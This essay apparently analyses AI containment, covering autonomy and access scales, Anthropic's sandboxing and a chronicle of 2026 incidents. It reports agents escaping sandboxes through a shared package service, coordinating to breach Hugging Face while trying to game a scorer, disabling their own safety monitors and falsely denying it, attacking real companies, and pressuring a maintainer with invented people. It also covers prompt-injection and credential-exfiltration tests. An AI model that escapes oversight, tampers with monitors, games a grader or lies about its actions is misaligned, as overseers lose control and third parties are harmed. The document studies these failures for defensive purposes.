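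| Level | The user is | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An operator | The user plans the work and calls on the agent for searches and summaries |
| 2 | A collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | A consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise |
| 4 | An approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a decision signed off |
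| 5 | An observer | The agent finishes alone, while the user can watch a log and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", which is roughly what an agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

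Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale runs from level 0 to level 5 and is adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. It grades which tasks a system can perform without direction, so it partly measures competence, whereas Feng and colleagues grade how much involvement the developer has designed for the user. The same level number or name can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning that the AI gives advice when asked. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is the consultant and the AI is in charge of the work.

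Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, testers gradually add human help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its autonomy level. This would work well for an agent that stops when it needs help, but an agent that never asks for help and usually fails would get a low autonomy level because it needs a lot of help to succeed, even though nobody supervises it in ordinary use. For containment, it would be better to record what the agent does when nobody answers.

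Level 4 is the hardest to assess because approval may mean very little. Feng and colleagues worry that users will stop reading the requests, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this. They also argue that a level 4 agent can be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a quick click to proceed.

Even careful approval can fail if it covers only single steps. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that somebody could approve 47 reasonable operations without ever approving their combined outcome. Huang's main example is an entrepreneur who was building software with Replit's programming agent and had written his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. It also created 4,000 fake users. Like OpenAI's instruction to post only to Slack, the entrepreneur's restrictions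 were requests, not enforced limits. Huang would rather have users approve a description of the end state before the work begins. That should help when they can describe the end state precisely, but people often give work to an agent because they can't.

### Three products from one company

Anthropic's article describes three products that run Claude with different combinations of these limits.

Claude.ai can run code that Claude writes, using a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container has its own files for the length of a session and can't access the user's computer. The blast radius, or the most damage the system could do within its boundaries, is therefore very small for the user. The range of useful work is also very small, because the agent has no lasting workspace. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect its own servers, and to protect customers from one another.

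Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's own machine and isn't much use without access to the user's files. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this was reasonable because most users were programmers who could judge the requests. But users approved about 93% of them, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. The company then added a sandbox that lets the agent change files inside the project folder without asking and blocks the network by default. According to Anthropic, this cut permission requests by 84%.

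Claude Cowork does office work for people who may not know what a command is, so asking them to approve commands would not achieve much. Anthropic instead put the agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The agent can reach only the folders the user has chosen, and passwords stay outside the virtual machine. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside, and no program outside could grant it exceptions. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic later moved the part that plans and talks to the user out of the virtual machine, but the agent still runs code inside it. The company says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and connections that code can use.

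Both percentages come from Anthropic, and neither measures risk. Approving 93% of requests was right if those requests were harmless. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them were dangerous, so the figure doesn't show that users were careless. The 84% is a drop in interruptions, and its effect on safety depends on which requests the sandbox removed. Suppose users would have refused 70 of every 1,000 requests under the old system. The sandbox leaves 160 requests. If it removed mainly harmless ones, most of the 70 might be among those 160, and users would be much more likely to notice them. If it removed requests at random, only about 11 of the 70 would be left for users to refuse, and the sandbox would have to deal with the other 59.

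Still, Anthropic sensibly recommends matching the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise. A tighter perimeter also lets a developer relax the supervision. For example, the company offers a container for Claude Code in which the agent has less access but more autonomy, because it can run unattended.

### Are the three limits independent?

A developer can change the limit on capability, access or autonomy without changing the other two, but the effects of the three limits depend on one another.

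A more capable system can do more with the same access. Anthropic has found that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but, when pursuing a goal, are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says that whether safety measures are sufficient depends on the capability of the system they constrain, and that researchers dispute whether any measures could be sufficient for highly capable systems. Greater capability also weakens human supervision, because as agents write longer and more ambitious commands, even a programmer finds it harder to notice when an agent has gone off track.

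Access can restore a capability that the developer removed, as happened when O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models the missing information. It can also grant more than anyone intended. Claude Cowork's network limit was a list of approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service for the product to work. That service also accepts uploaded files, and an outside party reported to Anthropic that files from a user's folder could end up in a stranger's account. The data got out even though the network limit worked as specified. Anthropic concluded that each approved address is "a capability grant", because it lets the agent do anything that anyone can do there. The company has since added a filter inside the virtual machine that lets a request through to the service only if it carries the session's own key.

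For this reason, no rating of an agent's limits can be permanent. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The certificate would apply only to a specified model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly note that one model can have very different profiles depending on the tools developers attach to it.

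Some limits hold regardless of the others. Suppose an agent pays a small firm's bills from an account that contains €5,000 and has no overdraft. However clever the agent is, and whether or not anybody checks its payments, it can't pay out more than €5,000. If the firm also lets it send emails, a weak model might confuse a few customers, but a strong one could persuade a customer to sign a ruinous contract, and the loss could be far more than €5,000. A limit on access caps the damage only if the agent has no other way to cause it, which is easier to arrange for an agent with one narrow job.

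### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre bases a policy on how such properties combine. He argues that the danger is greatest in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) and high intelligence (its competence at those tasks). He thinks this combination is what makes humans so effective, and that it would allow machines to replace people entirely.

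Aguirre considers systems with only one of the properties the least troubling. For example, a program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. Systems with two have more uses and more risks. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled but can only drive, while a brilliant adviser that never acts is general and intelligent but passive. He would prohibit systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts, at least until people know how to control them. Below that level, developers of systems that combine all three would be strictly liable for any harm unless they showed that their system was weak, narrow or passive. As a backstop, he suggests capping the computation used to train a model at 10^27 operations and the speed at which it runs at 10^20 operations per second. The great advantage of these caps is that people can count operations,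 although Aguirre admits that computation is a very imperfect proxy for capability.

In March 2025, Aguirre thought that existing systems lacked at least one of generality, capability and autonomy. General-purpose models have since become more autonomous and can now work for days with little supervision. Aguirre also notes that pushing hard on one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, a developer can't rely on a highly capable model remaining a passive adviser, especially after publishing its weights.

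The triple intersection is a good guide to the risk of losing control, but it is less reliable for other kinds of harm. Aguirre suggests that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses might deserve stricter regulation even if it were narrow and passive. His three properties also leave out access. An ordinary program that controls a power station can do more damage than a much more intelligent system that is not connected to anything.

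### What "more contained" can mean

The levels on all these scales are ordered, but they don't show how far apart they are, just as places in a race don't show the gaps between runners. The scales also have no common unit, so no one can say how many levels of autonomy are worth one level of access.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles of four systems illustrate the consequences of this. Their remaining dimension, goal complexity, measures how well a system can break a complicated goal into smaller ones and balance them.

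| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo scores lower than the car in every column, so it is more limited however the columns are weighted. Claude and the car are harder to compare, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but Claude is more general. Adding up the columns gives Claude 13 and the car 14, which would make Claude slightly more limited. But if we count generality three times, because we worry most about systems that can be applied to any task, Claude gets 19 and the car 18. This ranking depends on the weights, and the scales give no basis for choosing them.

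We can call one system more contained than another, without qualification, only if it is at least as limited in capability, access and autonomy, and more limited in at least one of them. A company that puts a more capable model into the same sandbox, with the same permissions, therefore makes its system less contained.

Many comparisons won't pass the test, and for those we have to say which harm we mean. Claude Cowork is better contained than the original Claude Code against password theft, because it keeps the user's passwords out of the agent's reach. But the original Claude Code had to ask before every change, so it may have been better contained against the agent ruining a document in its working folder, if the user was still reading the requests.

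## How well do layered boundaries hold?

Developers usually use more than one boundary. They might run an agent in a sandbox, filter its network connections and have a second model check its actions, so that one failure doesn't necessarily lead to harm. The extra layers add less safety if they tend to fail together.

### Shared weaknesses

Suppose an agent has to get past three layers to do harm, and each layer fails in one run out of 20. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run out of 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). But suppose one run in 100 involves a weakness that defeats all three, such as a password that works on every layer. Then all three fail about once in 100 runs, although each layer still fails once in 20. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases.

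A fourth layer of the same quality would reduce the failure rate of the system with independent layers to one in 160,000 runs. If the shared weakness defeats the fourth layer too, the system with that weakness still fails about once in 100 runs.

Even independent layers will eventually fail together if enough agents run behind them. If the chance of all the layers failing in a single run is one in 8,000, the chance of at least one such failure in 10,000 runs is 1 − (7,999/8,000)^10,000, or about 71%.

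### One defence under repeated attack

One layer is the model's own resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, about 0.1% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt after each failure, 5–6% succeeded.

If the attempts were independent, about 9.5% of persistent attackers (1 − 0.999^100) should have succeeded. The real figure may be lower because some scenarios resist almost every attack, so repeating the attempt achieves little. Rounding could also explain the gap, since a single-attack success rate of 0.06%, which rounds to 0.1%, would give about 5.8% after 100 independent attempts. Either way, a defence that stopped about 99.9% of single attacks let through roughly one persistent attacker in 18.

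An average can also hide a serious weakness. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code malicious instructions that looked like routine work. Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts with those instructions. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences depend on what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instructions. A second defence that depended on the user's wishes would probably have failed too. A network limit that blocks the transfer works regardless of who asked for it, so it adds much more protection than another check of the same kind.

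### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent ran in a sandbox without direct internet access and got the software packages it needed from a shared internal service. OpenAI also ran the models without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because it wanted to measure their full ability.

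OpenAI intended to keep the agents away from both the internet and one another. The package service turned out to be a weak point in both restrictions:

- On 12 May, during a training run, an agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. An internal team noticed some of this activity at around the same time.
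- On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages through the service. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it without the weaknesses they had found.
- On 7 July, cyber evaluations resumed. Agents reached the internet again early the next day.
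- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.
- On 20 July, after an alert about its own systems the day before, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

The agents ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service and downloaded four of its private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

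METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

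OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions online. But METR says they had already worked out how to produce the correct answers and wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. In METR's account, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR's evidence has limits. Its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

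The agents' communication undermines the earlier calculation, which treated every run as a separate trial. If 10,000 isolated agents each have a one-in-8,000 chance of getting out, we should expect one or two to succeed. If they can exchange messages, one success may be enough to get all of them out. METR found that the agents worked together to reach milestones they could not have reached alone.

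OpenAI's container did not reliably isolate tests from one another or reset securely, both of which Babcock and colleagues list as requirements. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package service.

### Networks left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, comprising six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In these evaluations, a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding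 between Anthropic and an outside partner.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

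In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review missed this incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

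Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. That implies Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left public offers of cooperation and instructions that later agents found and used.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that several cases came close and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it.

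### The autumn disclosures

More incidents at OpenAI followed. In *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, Collins (2026) reported one that the company had not initially made public. Ten days later, in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, Forlini (2026) covered OpenAI's first reports under a new disclosure framework.

Then, on 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the escape to a gap in the network filtering and reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI had upgraded its security after July, but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) notes that the upgrades were insufficient.

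In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (October 2026) reported on cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two as "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

In two cases later that month, agents weakened the monitoring itself. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the company's chat service. An agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but treated routine coding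 instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

### Containment and authority

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, argues that some incidents are not containment failures. The main example in its review (CoSAI, 2026) is a consumer agent in Australia that used Claude and was trying to book a gym class. The agent had legitimate access to the gym's booking service, but the service did not check who owned a booking, and the agent cancelled a stranger's reservation. CoSAI calls this a failure of authorization, which determines what an agent may do with a service its sandbox lets it reach, whose property it may affect, and up to what limit.

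The distinction is useful because a stronger sandbox would not have helped the stranger. But if the gym's computer had blocked anyone from cancelling another customer's booking, it would have limited the agent without relying on the agent's good behaviour. This is containment in the wide sense, whereas CoSAI uses the word for something closer to confinement.

The table sorts the 2026 incidents by what went wrong. Its first row comes from CoSAI's account of a test that Anthropic reported in April.

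| Incident | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos Preview | A boundary broke after a simulated user asked the model to get out | The model emailed a researcher, and posted details of its escape online without being asked |
| OpenAI's agents, May to July | Boundaries broke repeatedly | The intrusion at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | A network filter had a gap, and the kill switch failed | A second pause in training |
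| Anthropic's evaluations, from January | A misconfiguration left the internet open | Unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents |
| AISI's tests, July | No boundary stopped agents from contacting real people online | 19 unsanctioned actions, the most serious of them unsuccessful |
| The gym booking, reported in August | An agent misused access that it legitimately had | A stranger lost a reservation |
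| OpenAI's coding agents, October | Agents used their authority over code to weaken monitoring | Missing safeguards, and one false denial |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A gap in a filter could count as a misconfiguration, and CoSAI treats AISI's case as a containment failure even though AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. The categories still matter because the remedies differ. Anthropic could have prevented its four incidents by closing a connection, but OpenAI had already closed the direct connection.

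Misused authority is probably the hardest problem to fix with layers. OpenAI's coding agents needed to edit code to be useful, and they could also edit the monitoring. CoSAI recommends keeping logs and security alerts where an agent can't change them, and that an agent delegating work pass on no more authority than it has. Neither rule helps much when an agent's legitimate authority is already too broad.

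### Noticing that a boundary has failed

In many of these incidents, nobody noticed the failure promptly. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that containment depends on detection. She says laboratories quickly tightened restrictions after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models.

The dates support her. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and neither of the two organisations it first reached after its July review had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. AISI was much faster, but its agents still acted for about three days before a general security alert exposed them.

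AISI terminated every run within an hour of the alert. The agents were active for about 73 hours, 72 of them before the alert. Detecting the first action within an hour would have reduced the total to about two hours, while a faster response to the alert would have saved at most an hour. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations while they run and to block actions outside their scope.

Detection doesn't help if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that agents were using the package service in unintended ways, but let the evaluation continue. Under the company's new procedure, on-call teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew the details of that incident,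 so the estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would detect a new one.

Monitors can also share a weakness with the model they watch. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was taking place. However, Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

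Stronger isolation can make detection harder. Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, prevents a company's security software from seeing what the agent is doing. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records afterwards but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Were the models too strong or the containers too weak?

One reading of the events of 2026 is that sufficiently capable systems will defeat containment. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws. They were back on the internet less than two days after the company rebuilt the package service, and another model escaped in September despite further upgrades. According to CoSAI, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped a test sandbox in August to fetch answers it was supposed to work out.

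The other reading is that people built these containers badly. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the package service, and on 19 July agents gained further control of its machines through a flaw that was already public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company failed to act on several warnings.

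These readings conflict less than they seem to, because whether a container is adequate depends on the model it has to hold. OpenAI and AISI both had containers that became inadequate as models improved. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

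The incidents are stronger evidence that existing containers were too weak for these models than that no container could hold them. None of the accounts describes a container with a proof like seL4's, or one whose layers were truly independent. In Anthropic's products, widely used isolation tools have been dependable, while the parts the company built itself have been weaker. However, on 9 July one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. A separate network control then blocked its attempt to reach the internet, as a second layer should, but the agent got past that control through the package service. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment and added two independent layers of network isolation. Showing that these changes are enough will take a period without a serious escape, and monitoring good enough to notice one.

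The models' behaviour matters as well as their ability. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security (CyberScoop, *OpenAI*). In July, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. It later moved towards OpenAI's view, deciding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

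Newer models did not always behave worse. In simulated tests based on that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A model that attempts fewer escapes tests its containment less often, but this does not settle whether developers should rely on that tendency.

### Test conditions and missing cases

Most of the evidence comes from tests with reduced safeguards, and several of the tests instructed models to hack something, so we can infer little from it about how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its production setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. A 100-fold improvement elsewhere would reduce a failure rate of one in 100 to one in 10,000, which would still mean about 100 failures in a million ordinary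 runs.

These estimates come from the developers, who tested their own safeguards after they knew what had gone wrong. Anthropic also warns that its reconstructions may not predict how models behave in the real world, because they really are simulations. The gym booking and OpenAI's October cases happened during everyday work, so reduced safeguards can't explain every incident.

We also can't calculate a general failure rate from the published incidents. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those runs had an open connection. If only 600 did, the rate among them would be one in 100. Companies also rarely publish how many attempts their boundaries blocked, so we don't see most of the cases where containment worked. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers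 to investigate the worst.

The number of undetected failures is harder still to estimate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two separate catches, multiplying their sizes, and dividing by the number of fish that appear in both. Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its wider search found four, including the original three, so the same method gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would suggest that none are missing. But the method assumes that the two searches miss incidents independently, and both relied on AI systems to read transcripts. If those systems tend to overlook a certain kind of incident, both searches would have missed it.

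## Should "contained" be a yes-or-no judgement?

Nobody has built a machine that is certain to leak nothing, and seL4's developers admit that real hardware has channels their proof leaves out. If "contained" means that nothing gets out, no AI system is contained, and engineers who call one contained are wrong. Yet they do seem to mean something by the word, and a regulator who asks whether a model is contained needs an answer. Philosophers and linguists have argued about a similar puzzle with the word "flat" since the 1970s.

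### Is anything flat?

The philosopher Peter Unger argued in *Ignorance* (1975) that hardly anything is flat, and David Lewis retells the argument in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). If you think the pavement is flat, you will probably still agree that your desk is flatter. But nothing can be flatter than something flat, so the pavement isn't flat. Unger can then find something flatter than the desk, and so on.

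Unger called such words "absolute terms" because they name a limit. A flat surface has no bumps or curves. Stoutenburg, in *Unger's Argument from Absolute Terms*, describes Unger's test for them. We can paraphrase "very flat" as "very nearly flat", but we can't paraphrase "very bumpy" as "very nearly bumpy", because a surface that is only nearly bumpy isn't bumpy. Unger cared about this because he thought "certain" was an absolute term too. If knowing something requires being certain of it, and people are hardly ever perfectly certain, then they know hardly anything.

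None of these writers discusses containment, so applying the argument to AI extends their work. A model in a locked room with no network is better contained than one in an ordinary sandbox, and shielding the room against radio signals contains it better still. If "contained" is an absolute term, each comparison shows that the weaker arrangement doesn't contain the model, and there may always be a stronger arrangement.

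Lewis accepts that "flat" is absolute but thinks Unger is "changing the score". In ordinary conversation, the bumps on the pavement are too small to matter, so it is true enough to call the pavement flat. Comparing the pavement with the desk makes those bumps relevant and raises the standard of precision. The pavement isn't flat under the raised standard, but that doesn't show that anyone was wrong to call it flat under the original one. Lewis's other example is "France is hexagonal", which is acceptable in many conversations but not in others.

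On this view, an engineer can truthfully say that a sandbox contains a model, even if the model could signal one bit an hour by making the processor run hotter, as long as nobody in the conversation needs to worry about a leak that slow.

Stoutenburg doesn't think this rescues ordinary claims. If two surfaces differ in how bumpy they are, at most one of them can be flat, whatever kind of surface we are discussing. He points out that people often say useful things that are false, such as "I'll be there in a minute". "The model is contained" might be another useful falsehood, which would be fine in casual conversation but a problem in a sworn statement to a regulator. A company can avoid the problem by stating the tolerance. "We tested these four channels, and together they leak less than one bit an hour" can be literally true whichever theory is correct.

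### Forty per cent contained

Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, explain why this argument arises for some adjectives but not others. The scale for "tall" has no top, so how tall is tall enough depends on context. Other adjectives have scales with an endpoint, which normally serves as the standard. "Open" and "wet" apply to anything above the minimum, so a door that is ajar is open, while "closed" and "flat" require the maximum. Adding "half" is one way to tell these two kinds apart, since a half-open door is open but a half-dead plant isn't dead.

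By this test, "contained" seems to work like "closed". Fire services report that a wildfire is 40% contained when crews have secured about 40% of its edge, but nobody would call that fire contained. A container that leaks a little is leaky, just as a table with a little water on it is wet. This may be why a single escape seems to refute a claim of containment, however many other attempts the container stopped.

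Fire crews can say that a wildfire is 40% contained because they can walk or fly around its edge and measure it. There is no known total to measure against for AI, because nobody can list in advance every channel out of a computer or every way that an answer might influence a reader. A company that described its model as "90% contained" would therefore have to explain what the figure was a percentage of.

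Kennedy and McNally also discuss loose uses, such as saying that a large theatre is empty when a few people have turned up. They suggest that the sentence may be strictly false but close enough to the truth, and that the context determines how close it has to be. Lewis would call it true by the standard in force. For containment, which account is right makes little practical difference, because on either one the speaker and the listener have to agree on which leaks they are ignoring.

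Lewis observed that people can raise a standard of precision more easily than they can lower it. A critic can therefore answer any claim of containment by naming a smaller leak, and will usually seem to have won. Lewis saw no reason to think the higher standard more correct. But people can't always ignore small leaks as they ignore small bumps in a pavement, because a capable system or a thief may search for exactly the leak that everyone agreed to ignore. The sensible reply to the critic is to ask whether the system or thief could use that leak to do the harm in question. For example, a very slow leak may give away an encryption key but not a model's weights.

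### The case for a line

Context can settle what "contained" means, but that alone doesn't make it a good idea to judge containment as yes or no. There are, however, several reasons to judge it that way.

If an agent deletes a file, an engineer can restore it from a backup if the company has one, but nobody can recall model weights once an agent has published them. Knowing that containment is good on average is little help in deciding whether to allow an action that can't be undone.

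An adversary needs only one way out. Suppose an auditor scores five boundaries from 0 to 10, giving four of them 10 and the last one 0. The average is 8, but the system is open. This is a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't quite show that the judgement must be yes or no. The auditor could instead rate the whole system by its lowest score, and that rating would still be a matter of degree.

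A better reason for drawing a line is that rules need one. An on-call engineer can follow an instruction to stop a run that has reached the internet, but an instruction to stop it when containment has become unsatisfactory will lead to a discussion. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends a boundary that is "absolute and always-on" where the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions. Noninterference shows that at least some such lines can be exact, since a system either has the property or lacks it.

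Finally, graded standards tend to drift. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. The company wrote that month that it would have refused outright to do so a year earlier. It explained that risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood while the possible damage has grown. It added that refusing to deploy agents means giving up more as they take over the work of whole teams.

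Accepting more possible damage in exchange for a lower chance of failure could be a sound decision. If the chance of a failure falls from 1% to 0.1% while the possible damage rises from 10 to 50, the expected damage halves, from 0.1 to 0.05. But the worst case is now five times as bad, and the decision depends on an estimate of a rare event. If the chance had really fallen only to 0.5%, the expected damage would have risen to 0.25. Repeated small increases are also a risk. If a company lets the possible damage grow by 10% a month, it more than triples in a year, even though no single month's increase looks large enough to object to.

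A firm line can move too, but the move is easier to see than gradual drift. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge was about as close to a yes-or-no commitment as these policies get, and it lasted only until competition made it hard to keep. Still, Anthropic had to rewrite a public policy to remove it, and journalists noticed. Outsiders know about the gradual change in Claude's access only because Anthropic's engineers chose to mention it.

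### The case for degrees

A single standard for containment would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. A model that summarises meetings needs less containment than one trained to find software flaws. How much a model needs also depends on its job. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can also change the live one. If developers had to meet the strictest standard for everything, they would probably ignore it or stop using agents for safe work.

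Recording only whether a system escaped also throws away information. Suppose two containers each go through 1,000 test runs without an escape. In one, the inner layer stops every attempt. In the other, agents get through the inner layer 50 times before the outer layer stops them. Both would be labelled "contained", but the second is much closer to failing, and its developers can study the records of those 50 breaches to learn why.

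The label can also reassure people about the wrong thing. When an outsider showed that files could leak from Claude Cowork through an approved address, the sandbox was working as designed. A certificate that the sandbox had passed its tests would have been accurate, but it would not have helped a user whose files had leaked.

People who prefer a yes-or-no judgement can answer that numbers also give false assurance. A rating of 8.3 out of 10 looks more scientific than "yes", but the decimal would mostly reflect how somebody chose to weight capability, access and autonomy. They can also say that a company under pressure will always find a score that looks good enough. People who prefer degrees can answer that irreversible harm is still a matter of probability, and that a yes-or-no verdict stops people asking how probable the harm is without making it any less likely.

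Pittman and Soboleski (2018), in *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, make a related complaint that containment research "presupposes a binary world", and they hope later work will move away from this. The binary they mainly object to is a zero-sum contest between humans and a hostile AGI, so their complaint isn't clear support for treating containment as a matter of degree. Their own scheme also contains some sharp divisions. One of its axioms is that an agent either is autonomous or isn't, which is hard to reconcile with the levels of autonomy that other researchers use. They do place security on a spectrum.

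Their complaint still matters here because an all-or-nothing standard would make sense if every AI system were an enemy trying to take over, since any gap might let one succeed. The agents in the 2026 incidents were mostly trying to finish a task. Some of their escapes did very little harm and others did a good deal, so a standard that treats them all as the same failure wouldn't help anyone decide which gaps to fix first.

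### How reactors and laboratories do it

Other industries that contain dangerous things combine measurement with a yes-or-no judgement by measuring first and then setting a threshold on the measurement.

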